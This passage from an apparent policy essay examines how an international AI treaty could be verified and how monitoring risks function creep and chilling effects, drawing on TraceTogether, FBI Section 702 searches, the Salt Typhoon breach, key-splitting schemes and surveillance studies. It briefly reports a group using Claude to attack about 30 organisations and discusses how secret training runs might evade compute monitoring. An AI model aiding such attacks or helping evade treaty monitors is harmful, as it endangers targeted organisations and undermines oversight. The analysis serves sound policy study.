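The last arrangement is close to MIRI's treaty. It needs inspectors in data centres but no access to anyone's algorithms, so it is the least intrusive for companies that only run existing models. It is much more restrictive for people who want to do AI research.

### From monitoring machines to monitoring people

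Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This closes a gap, since better algorithms could eventually make the limits on training useless. But an idea for a better algorithm leaves almost no trace. To find out whether a scientist was working on one, a verifier would have to read their notes, question their colleagues or follow their communications. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions would be narrow and that inspectors would verify them in several ways. They accept that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but argue that the current race creates more, partly because governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance.

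On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter on AI 2040 asked for stricter controls. Researchers would need a security clearance to learn about advanced methods, with an investigation into the stability of their lives, their politics and their exposure to blackmail. Passing on the knowledge would be a serious crime. An AI 2040 co-author replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to them if governments could reduce the harm (AI Futures Project). Another participant noted that if officials from both countries sat in every laboratory, both governments would learn of any dangerous breakthrough and could use it in secret.

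Interviews and whistleblower programmes affect fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest that reports should be confidential and limited to violations of the agreement. If each person in a secret project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87 per cent with 100 participants and 18 per cent with ten. Rewards could raise those odds, though they would also encourage false accusations. Interviewers could use better lie detectors if anyone invents them, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

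Astral Codex Ten rejects the charge that Plan A would create a "global panopticon". It mainly compares the plan to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, which is a nuisance for them, but most people don't notice. Training one frontier model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, so governments could leave private machines alone. The comparison is imperfect, because pharmacies must also record every patient who buys such a medicine, while Plan A has no equivalent register of AI users. Providers could run most everyday services without keeping users' conversations, though only on models behind the frontier and with filters against misuse.

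From about 2030, Plan A would ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Astral Codex Ten calls this a real loss of freedom. If production of consumer hardware roughly doubled from its current level, governments might also tax the hardware or require chips that cannot train AI.

This defence depends on the plan being temporary. Astral Codex Ten itself says that once ordinary academic equipment can train a dangerous AI, neither government could be sure that the other was complying. Preventing this situation indefinitely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A avoids the problem by ending before this happens, which a reflection period of centuries could not do.

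### False alarms, human judgement and small laboratories

More layers produce more false alarms. If each of the six layers has a 5 per cent chance a year of raising a false alarm about an honest state, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26 per cent in a year and 95 per cent in ten. The parties could agree to act only when two layers raise the alarm. That would reduce the yearly chance of a false accusation to about 3 per cent, but also cut the chance of detecting the secret training run in the earlier example from 98 to 85 per cent.

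Someone then has to decide whether an alarm means cheating. A commenter on Naci's system overview doubted that any device could settle this, since a faulty sensor and a real violation may look alike. MIRI's Executive Council would be poorly placed to judge, because at first its only members would be the two parties most likely to be in dispute. Plan A relies more on deterrence, with each side's newest computers within the other's reach. That discourages deliberate cheating but could make a mistaken accusation more dangerous.

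Critics also argue that Plan A verifies machines much better than it verifies the conduct of the people in charge. An official may dismiss an unusual reading because an investigation would be embarrassing, or approve a risky model because they want the programme to succeed. AI Futures Project's own list of possible failures includes regulators who defer to companies and leaders who underestimate the danger. The project's best answer is total transparency, which would let outsiders examine the same evidence and object, though they could not make a president listen.

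Another worry is that a small laboratory will discover a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. Defenders of Plan A reply that around 90 per cent of algorithmic progress has depended on large-scale computing, and *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes the reply that sudden breakthroughs on much smaller machines have been rare. This is reasonable over a decade but less reassuring over a century. A 1 per cent chance each year would add up to about 10 per cent over ten years and 63 per cent over a hundred.

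### Prospects for an agreement

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario assumes the political change it needs. He reports that its authors individually give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening and estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, the agreement would have less than a 4 per cent chance of avoiding both outcomes for 50 years.

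Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, has since changed his mind about how to begin. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he favours regulating AI in the United States first, then inviting China to match it. He expects this to slow China as well, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. The United States could start without verifying anything abroad, but it would have to trust his estimate of how much China depends on that work.

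American and Chinese officials already talk about AI, but these talks do not commit either government to letting inspectors into its data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025) said that trusted and confidential ways to check claims about AI could help prevent an arms race. The brief gives the board's independent view and binds no state. Harack and colleagues expect severe political resistance to detailed checks on AI in mobile weapons, but think governments could make other agreements easier by funding research now. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government fund such research and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre (IFP). It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing that would not require China's consent.

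## Who decides what the monitors look for

An inspectorate that tracked AI chips would have sensors, taps and access to many buildings, which a later government might use for other purposes. Monitoring stays narrow only while nobody can expand it unnoticed, and flow governance in structured transparency deals with this problem. Monitoring can expand when the law gives more people access to the data, the operator's staff break the rules, or an intruder takes over the system.

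### Contact tracing and the police in Singapore

Singapore's TraceTogether programme shows how function creep can begin with a law already in force. The TraceTogether app, and later a small token, exchanged Bluetooth signals with nearby devices so health officials could find people who had been close to a Covid-19 patient. Neither recorded locations, and each device deleted its encrypted records after 25 days.

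In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, described the data as "only used for contact tracing", according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore to give out coronavirus tracing devices called TraceTogether Tokens*. The government also promised on its website that the token would "only be used to fight the COVID-19 pandemic" (Gov.sg's *Seniors to receive their first batch of TraceTogether Tokens* (2020)). By January 2021, 78 per cent of residents were taking part.

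On 4 January a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Minister of state Desmond Tan replied that the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data, including TraceTogether's, for a criminal investigation (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day Balakrishnan admitted that he "had not thought of" the code when he gave his assurances (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*).

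The government acknowledged its error on 8 January and promised legislation, which parliament passed on 2 February. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, explains that the law limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Officials who misused the data could face a fine of S$20,000, two years in prison or both.

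The police therefore gained no new power in 2021, and the February law reduced the one they had. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody in the government had corrected the ministers' assurances for months. Anyone could read the app's published source code, but nobody could have learned from it what the Criminal Procedure Code allowed. The design did limit how much data the police could get. According to Balakrishnan, they had to make someone hand over a phone or token, which would hold at most 25 days of contacts.

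### Improper searches by the FBI

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. When one of these foreigners exchanges messages with an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too. The FBI may search the resulting database for a particular American without a warrant, but only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

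FBI staff broke that rule many times. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article by Locke Step, reports that a surveillance court opinion of April 2022 counted more than 278,000 improper searches. The people searched for included protesters arrested after the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The Justice Department concluded that only eight of the search terms in the donor case were connected closely enough to foreign influence to justify their use.

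The Office of the Director of National Intelligence first reported that the FBI had searched Section 702 data for Americans up to 3.4 million times in the year to November 2021, then revised this to just under 3 million after removing duplicates. The figure fell to about 119,000 the next year and about 5,500 in 2024. One reason was that the FBI changed its software, which had searched the data by default, so that staff had to choose to include it.

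Congress made 56 changes to the programme in 2024, according to CyberScoop (2026). The Justice Department's inspector general later found that 98.6 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules in the year to April 2025. At the 2024 volume of searches, that rate would mean fewer than 80 improper searches a year.

However, the compliance rate covers only searches that the FBI recorded as searches. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts narrow a broad set of results to one American's messages without the required approval or records. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling* reports that the government missed a September deadline to publish the ruling or a summary. Nobody outside the government can say how many searches analysts made with these filters, and critics in Homeland Security Newswire's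 *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argue that the filters kept them out of both the audits and the yearly counts.

### The breach of the wiretap systems

American telephone companies must be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, so their networks contain wiretap systems. In 2024 investigators found that hackers linked to the Chinese state, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of these companies. According to the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, the hackers stole customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests (FBI and CISA (2024)). ASIS International, a security-industry association, lists the wiretap systems among what the hackers obtained.

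The Record reports that the targets included officials from both presidential campaigns and that investigators could not say how far the breach extended. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage its own wiretaps. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the system held surveillance data and personal information about people under investigation. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes the hackers as linked to China.

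A foreign government that obtains a list of surveillance targets can learn which of its agents are under suspicion. During a reflection period, a defector could use the list to learn whether inspectors had noticed a secret laboratory. An intruder who could edit the list might do more harm by removing the laboratory, since the removal would not lead anyone to complain of being watched.

AI reduces the human work such attacks require. The group that used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025 left much of the work to the model, and AI systems were much better at hacking by late 2026. An attacker with many AI agents can try hundreds of targets at once, including small treaty bodies that skilled human hackers might once have ignored. Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses first, but repairing an old telephone network takes time, and nobody can take back stolen records.

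### Splitting keys among rivals

A *k-of-n threshold* like SecureDNA's is one protection against both dishonest staff and intruders. It splits a key into shares held by *n* parties, any *k* of whom can use the key together.

Suppose three rival governments want any two of them to be able to unlock a monitor's settings with the secret number 7. A computer draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by a randomly chosen 4 with each step. The line's heights after one, two and three steps are 11, 15 and 19, and each government receives one of these points. Any two governments can draw the line through their points and trace it back to 7, but one government alone cannot, because a line through a single point could start at any height. To require all three governments, the computer would use a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems calculate with remainders, as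 in the earlier encryption examples, and can create the points without anybody holding the whole secret number.

The next table assumes five key-holders. Its last two columns show the chance that an intruder obtains enough shares in a year if each holder independently has a 2 or 20 per cent chance of losing its share to a break-in.

| Shares needed | Holders who can block a change | Intruder succeeds, at 2 per cent | Intruder succeeds, at 20 per cent |
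|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 17 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 150 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 in 310 million | 1 in 3,100 |

If AI made each break-in ten times as likely, an intruder's chance of obtaining three shares would rise about 750-fold. Replacing the shares every few weeks, as SecureDNA does, would lower that chance.

A high threshold is less dangerous for a monitor's target list than for the chip licences discussed earlier. If two governments refuse to renew a licence, computers stop, but if they refuse to add a target, the monitor keeps using its existing list. In both cases, at least some of the key-holders should be rivals, who are less likely to agree on an abuse.

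### A public record of secret orders

Split keys can prevent an unauthorised search, and a public log helps outsiders detect one afterwards. Each log entry can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it. Altering an old entry would change every later fingerprint, and anyone who had kept a copy of the log would notice.

The difficulty is that a public log of surveillance would warn the people under surveillance. American judges often seal surveillance orders and forbid companies to tell the customers concerned, and many supposedly temporary seals become permanent because the courts forget them. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a way for the public to check such orders without reading them:

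1. The judge posts a *commitment* to the order on the log, with the date when the seal expires. A commitment resembles a sealed envelope, since nobody can read the contents and the judge cannot replace them.
2. The police send their request to the company. They also post a commitment to it, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches an order on the log.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that they include only what the order allows.
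4. When the seal expires, the judge can reveal the order, and anyone can check that it matches the original commitment.

Frankle and colleagues cite a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on someone she was romantically interested in. Under their system, her forged orders would have had no matching entry from a judge.

The courts could also publish totals without revealing any judge's figures. Each judge would split their figure into twelve shares and send one to each of twelve regional appeal courts. The appeal courts would then add up the shares much as the three laboratories added their stocks earlier. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeal courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. Answering more complicated questions, such as how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times, took much longer.

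Even an unreadable entry can reveal that the local judge has approved surveillance. In a quiet district, that alone might lead a criminal gang to change its behaviour. Frankle and colleagues suggest that a judge could sign as an unnamed member of a larger group.

A more serious weakness is that police and a company can collude and post nothing to the log. Frankle and colleagues would have judges check the log when the data appear as evidence. This would deter investigators who need a conviction, but an intelligence agency may never take its case to court. The FBI's unrecorded searches exposed a similar weakness. Combining the log with split keys would help, because the key-holders could refuse to decrypt anything without a matching entry.

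### Open code, expiry dates and deletion

Publishing a monitor's code and target list lets outsiders look for hidden functions and unexpected targets. They also need evidence that the operator is running the published version, and, as the Singapore case shows, they should examine the laws governing access to the data.

Several teams could write separate programs to the same specification and compare the results, so that one team's error or secret addition would show up as a disagreement. This protection is imperfect because people tend to make similar mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

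An expiry date requires a government to seek renewal of its powers. In June 2026 House Democrats refused to renew Section 702 while Bill Pulte was acting director of national intelligence, because they feared that he would misuse the information (Michigan Public, 2026). The law lapsed on 12 June, but collection continued because the surveillance court had already authorised it until March 2027. In November Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Some senators wanted to attach the renewal to a larger bill, which reform groups said would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants.

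The lapse gave lawmakers leverage, but it did not stop the surveillance. An expiry date would be more effective if it also applied to the equipment, for example by making decryption keys unusable on the day the law lapsed.

Deleting raw data protects against new laws, dishonest employees and intruders, because nobody can open a deleted record. Singapore deleted its contact-tracing data by February 2024, except for data from one murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case of legal challenges (MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024)). Outsiders could not confirm the deletion by inspecting the closed app. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argues for an audit, although even auditors could not rule out a hidden copy.

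### Fixed rules and changeable rules

The main argument for fixed rules is that people tend to ask for exceptions after a murder or an attack, when a refusal looks callous. Balakrishnan said it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work (TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021)), and many people would agree if the data could identify a killer. The next exception may look just as reasonable. If a government had a 5 per cent chance each year of adding a new purpose, the chance of at least one addition would be 40 per cent over ten years and more than 99 per cent over a hundred. A limit that nobody can remove also gives people a better reason to accept the monitor.

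A monitor with a fixed list, however, could not respond to an invention like the glass bomb. It would also preserve its designers' mistakes, so a definition that wrongly covered harmless research would keep exposing scientists to suspicion. Software that its operators cannot update becomes insecure as people discover its flaws, and an intruder might eventually be the only person able to change it. Permanent rules would also bind later generations to today's view of what is dangerous, although a reflection period is supposed to let people revise such views.

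A system can partly combine the two. Designers can build some limits into the hardware, for example by leaving microphones out of launch-site scanners so that no later vote can turn on audio recording. Adding a target could require approval from four of five key-holders and a month's public notice, and the addition could lapse after a year unless the key-holders renewed it.

The rule for removing a target is harder to design. If two key-holders could remove one, they could quickly end an abusive search, but two governments planning to defect could also remove the act they intended to commit. The original list of irreversible acts should therefore be as hard to shorten as to extend, while two key-holders could be allowed to cancel later additions.

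A month's notice would be too slow if, as Bostrom fears, a dangerous discovery could spread within hours or days. The key-holders would need an emergency procedure, and anyone who wanted to abuse the system would have a reason to declare an emergency. Restricting each emergency decision to two weeks and publishing it afterwards would limit abuse, but two weeks is long enough to identify and arrest a protest's organisers. The possible harm depends heavily on what the sensors can collect. In two weeks, someone misusing chip records would mainly learn who had run large computations, while someone misusing Bostrom's "freedom tags" could learn almost everything people had said to one another.

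## How monitoring affects free moral inquiry

A reflection period depends on people questioning values that nearly everyone around them accepts. Bostrom warns that people who expect a permanent record of everything they say might become "guarded and blandly conventional", because they fear an outrage mob or a permanent mark on their CV. He adds that an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. People might then finish a perfectly enforced reflection period with much the same values they had at the start.

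### The case for private thought

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be true or contain part of the truth, and that even a false one forces other people to remember why they disagree with it. He thought social disapproval could silence people as effectively as law. He believed it did the most harm to people who were not heretics, because timid thinkers would abandon an argument for fear of where it might lead.

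Mill was defending free discussion, not privacy. Neil Richards, an American legal scholar, connects the two in *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013) and his book *Intellectual Privacy* (2015). People develop ideas by reading, thinking and talking to a few trusted friends. Richards argues that they need protection from observers at this stage, when an idea may still be confused or offensive. He also warns that surveillance gives watchers the power to blackmail, manipulate or discriminate against the people they watch.

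Around 1785 Jeremy Bentham, who designed the original panopticon prison, wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, then a capital crime in England. He never dared to publish it, and it first appeared in full in 1978. He could at least write it in private, but under Bostrom's panopticon a camera around his neck would have recorded every page.

### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

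A *chilling effect* occurs when people avoid lawful speech, reading or inquiry because they think they may be watched. It is hard to measure because researchers need to know what people would have said or read otherwise. They got an opportunity in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting data from large internet companies. Millions of people learned this at about the same time.

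The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb". The articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views were about 19 per cent lower after the June 2013 disclosures than before. Penney then fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013, both with and without the article on Hamas, whose readership had soared during two wars in Gaza.

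| | With the Hamas article | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate fall in monthly views | 853,586 | 540,318 |
| Fall as a share of all views in May 2013 | 29 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Trend before the disclosures | Rising slowly | Rising by about 30,000 a month |
| Trend afterwards | Still rising slowly | Falling by about 33,000 a month |

Both versions show an immediate fall, but the evidence for a lasting decline depends on leaving out one article. Leaving it out is reasonable, since its 1.2 million views in July 2014 were about 17 times its usual number. Still, that peak came a year after the disclosures and was higher than the peak during the 2012 war. Fear of surveillance evidently did not stop a very large number of people from reading about a group that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation.

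The drop in traffic may also have other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased interest in terrorism just before the disclosures. The months after the disclosures included two northern summers, when fewer people use Wikipedia, while the months before included only one. Penney's model accounted for total Wikipedia traffic, which should remove part of this problem. But The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that his counts for the 48 articles covered only desktop computers, and readers were moving to phones. That could explain some of the gradual decline, but hardly a sudden drop. Because the news could affect any internet user, Penney had no true control group and used articles about security agencies as a substitute.

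He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. Their answers averaged 2.62, slightly below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This suggests that a minority of readers avoided the topics while most kept reading about them.

Google searches changed less. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) examined searches in eleven countries for 282 terms that independent raters had judged for sensitivity. The Signpost puts the fall in sensitive searches at 5 per cent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the American change "small but definite" and said it was a wild exaggeration to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. A later version of the paper, quoted by The Intercept (2016), found that people searched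 less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

Changes in attitude did not always lead to changes in behaviour. In Germany, distrust of how governments and companies handled data rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, but only a minority of internet users said they had changed how they managed their data.

### Minority opinions and the legacy of the Stasi

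Defending an unpopular view in public takes more courage than reading an article in private. Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University studied public expression in an experiment published in 2016. She drew on the "spiral of silence", a theory that people who think the majority disagrees with them say less, which makes their opinion seem even rarer. According to the university's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*, she wanted to find out how government monitoring changes this pattern.

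Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants, chosen at random, that the government might monitor their online activity. She then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes in Iraq and asked how willing they would be to respond. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, most participants supported or tolerated surveillance. When reminded of it, these people were more willing to speak if they thought the majority agreed with them and less willing if they thought it disagreed. People who considered surveillance unjustified were about equally reluctant either way.

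Random assignment makes this better causal evidence than the Wikipedia figures. But the sample was small for comparing several groups, and participants reported how they would respond to an imaginary post. The result is worrying for a reflection period because the majority's supporters became more vocal as dissenters went quiet. Anyone judging the debate's progress by what was said would have overestimated how much people agreed.

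Evidence of much longer-lasting effects comes from East Germany, where the security service, the Stasi, ran a huge network of informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched areas could mislead, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. The central government had drawn the district borders in 1952 and gave the districts almost no powers of their own, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its territory, so the density of informers often changed at the border.

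Lichter and colleagues found that after German reunification, people from more heavily watched counties were less trusting, less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, a little over a third of the average density, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 46th. The same increase lowered monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

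These effects are modest for any one person, but they lasted after the surveillance ended. The border comparison makes it plausible that they are causal, though it cannot separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of betrayal. The informers were neighbours, colleagues and friends, and after 1992 people could read their files and learn who had reported on them. Rewards for reporting colleagues might damage friendships in the same way, but a sensor on a DNA synthesizer would not.

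### Actual and suspected surveillance

The NSA had been collecting data from internet companies for years before this became public in June 2013. Its surveillance did not suddenly expand that month, so any change in people's reading came from learning about it. Even a false rumour of surveillance can silence people whom nobody is watching. Surveillance that stays secret chills nobody beforehand, though it can still lead to blackmail or arrest. American courts have often refused to treat fear alone as an injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a challenge to the Army's monitoring of civilians, the Supreme Court held that a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific harm or the threat of one.

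Penney's later book, also called *Chilling Effects* (2025), criticises the usual explanation of why people fall silent, which is that they weigh the risk of punishment and decide to keep quiet. Penney told Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that people also conform without noticing, because our ancestors were less likely to survive if their group cast them out. If he is right, an official promise never to punish lawful opinions would remove only part of the chilling effect.

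The evidence for automatic conformity is mixed. In 2017 the psychologist Stephanie Northover and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that pictures of watching eyes did not make people more generous. Real cameras may affect people differently. Kiley Seymour and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney reported in late 2024 that people who knew cameras were filming them became aware of faces almost a second sooner than others, apparently without realising it. The experiment had only 54 participants and did not test whether being filmed changed what they were willing to say.

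Penney told Hendrix that he and the legal scholar Danielle Citron also found a chilling effect in Google searches and Wikipedia traffic after *Dobbs*, the 2022 U.S. Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Many states banned abortion at about the same time, so fear of surveillance would be difficult to separate from fear of the new laws.

People will not necessarily find an AI monitor that forgets what it reads less threatening than a human inspector. In 2024 Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek of Cornell University published four experiments on monitoring by algorithms and by people. In one, where participants proposed ideas for a theme park, more than 30 per cent of those who thought an AI was monitoring them criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7 per cent of those who thought a person was. Participants under AI monitoring also produced fewer ideas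 in one of the studies. They objected less when they believed that the system would help them improve and would not judge them, but no one could honestly say that of a monitor that looks for defectors.

### Whether people trust privacy-protecting designs

Contact-tracing apps provide some of the best evidence on whether technical privacy produces trust. A decentralised app keeps the record of encounters on each person's phone, while a centralised app sends it to a health authority. If technical privacy produced trust, people should have clearly preferred the decentralised app.

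Laszlo Horvath, Susan Banducci and Oliver James asked people in Britain to choose between imaginary apps. Participants preferred a centralised system run by the National Health Service, and reminding them about data breaches made no significant difference. In an American experiment with 1,963 people, Tianshi Li and colleagues (2021) found that personal characteristics, including general concern about privacy, mattered more than whether the app was decentralised. But another American survey, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2020), found a preference for decentralised storage. In Singapore, most residents had joined TraceTogether before ministers admitted that the police could obtain its data.

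People seem to judge a monitor by the organisation running it at least as much as by its engineering. This is reasonable, since few of them can check a cryptographic proof. When Ruba Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 60 users of messaging apps for a 2017 paper, most did not understand end-to-end encryption, and many thought a capable attacker could read their messages anyway. Designers could therefore make a monitor reveal less and still leave much of its chilling effect in place. People might also trust a monitor too much, speaking freely near one run by a popular institution that later betrays them.

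All these contact-tracing studies were about people's willingness to install an app during a pandemic. They did not test whether someone would defend an unpopular moral view near a monitor that could report only one agreed fact. Researchers could test that fairly cheaply by holding anonymous debates under different monitoring systems, explaining each system truthfully, and comparing the range of opinions people express.

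### Why moral arguments attract suspicion

Moral reformers often look dangerous to the people in charge. The FBI began tapping Martin Luther King's telephones in 1963, partly because it suspected that communists influenced him. During a reflection period, the people with the most to contribute might include those who think the period is a mistake and question the reasons for its ban. Some might argue that delaying space settlement wastes resources that could support enormous numbers of lives. Others might think that AI systems should replace humanity, or that humanity should die out peacefully to end suffering.

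People in a reflection period would also need to discuss the forbidden acts in detail. To decide whether to permit interstellar probes, they would have to ask how fast the probes could travel and whether anyone could stop them. Armstrong and Sandberg published such calculations, and a monitor looking for preparations to launch would probably have flagged their notes. Mill distinguished discussion from incitement. He thought people should be free to write that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Applying that distinction requires information about the setting and the audience, which a classifier reading one message may not have.

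A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate among people who write about sensitive moral questions. Suppose a country of 50 million people has 5,000 who write seriously about whether human extinction would be bad, and a monitor wrongly flags 20 per cent of them each year but only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The writers would receive about 1,000 of some 51,000 false flags, or 2 per cent, so the monitor's average accuracy would hardly change. Yet each writer would be 200 times as likely as anyone else to be wrongly flagged in a given year. Over ten years, if the years were independent, 89 per cent of the writers would be wrongly flagged at least once, and the rest would soon learn which subjects to avoid.

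AI models may make this problem worse. Some supporters of a reflection period expect AI to do much of the moral inquiry, so people might first try out a strange idea on a chatbot. A classifier that reads these conversations would examine ideas at the stage Richards wants to protect. Proposals to monitor AI researchers' notes and contacts have the same drawback.

### A locked synthesizer and a monitored conversation

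Penney identifies four factors that strengthen chilling effects: observation, uncertainty, personal targeting, and the power of whoever is watching. These factors help explain why a narrow physical control may harm inquiry much less than a search of messages, even one that sounds narrow.

| Factor | Monitor of conversations | Lock on a DNA synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | It reads questions, jokes and half-formed arguments | It checks only the DNA that someone tries to make |
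| Uncertainty | A writer cannot be sure which words will cause a report | The machine accepts or refuses the order at once |
| Personal targeting | A report can identify the writer and their contacts | A refusal identifies nobody, unless the machine also reports it |
| Power of the watcher | The operator could investigate or punish an opinion | The lock itself can only stop a particular job |

Physical controls such as locks, launch-site scanners and seals on plutonium stores don't stop a philosopher from arguing that engineered plagues are permissible. They begin to affect inquiry when they create records about people. For example, the American rule that screeners report flagged orders might lead some biologists to avoid listed organisms even when their work is lawful.

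Experience with earlier rules suggests that such effects can be limited. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the United States introduced background checks and other controls for laboratories that handled certain dangerous organisms. Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010) found that the numbers of papers and researchers publishing on anthrax and Ebola grew. But authors left the field faster than before, and each million dollars of funding produced between a fifth and a half as many papers. A large increase in funding probably hid some of the rules' discouraging effect.

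Chip controls have the same advantage as the synthesizer lock as long as they apply only to large data centres. They would lose much of that advantage if enforcers had to extend them to the computers people use to read and write.

### Security and openness in both directions

Too little enforcement can also narrow debate. Forty-five days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States passed the Patriot Act, which let investigators obtain library records under secret orders. A system that prevents attacks may therefore protect readers' privacy better than one that leaves governments to react in a panic. Bostrom suggests that effective policing could foster "a climate of trust" and make new kinds of social life possible. He also argues that strong surveillance and global governance together could make it safe to continue scientific research that societies might otherwise have to forbid.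 In his glass-bomb example, surveillance could in principle keep the physics departments open.

This is a strong argument for stopping violence, including violence against dissidents. It is a weaker argument for banning space settlement, since settling space does not intimidate people into silence. The argument also depends on how much extra security the monitoring provides. If a lock and a gate inspection would stop nearly as many defectors as cameras in every home, adding the cameras would frighten people more than it would protect them.

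David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, accepts that cameras will spread and asks who will control them. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin argues that mutual openness would let citizens expose abuses of power. He also expects it to discourage snooping, much as diners in a restaurant avoid staring because others would notice.

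Brin's proposal deals with one danger that encryption does not, since it lets citizens watch the people who hold the keys. But being watched does not always change what officials do. When the police in Washington, DC, randomly assigned body cameras to more than 2,000 officers, researchers detected no effect on the use of force or on complaints. The police kept the footage, so the trial did not fully test Brin's idea, and his second city might have worked better.

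Two-way openness offers less protection against fellow citizens. Mill worried about a disapproving public as well as a hostile government, and in Brin's second city everyone could see who had attended a meeting about human extinction. Being equally visible might harm an unpopular person much more than a powerful one. Open feeds from laboratories could also teach viewers how to make a pathogen. Enforcers could adopt the half of Brin's proposal that concerns officials, for example by publishing how often their searches were wrong, and leave ordinary conversations unrecorded.

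### From months to generations

Penney's data end about 15 months after the disclosures, and Stoycheff measured answers at a single moment. The Stasi operated for about 40 years, and Lichter and colleagues could follow its effects only through the decades after it closed. The time range of this evidence includes a reflection period of ten years but falls far short of one lasting centuries. Digital monitoring also differs from a network of informers. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) describes it as much more pervasive than offline surveillance, though easier to study.

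People might get used to monitoring and speak as freely as before, or they might equally get used to staying silent, particularly if they had grown up with the monitors. A fall in searches can show the start of a chilling effect, but after several generations there may be no unmonitored behaviour left to compare with.

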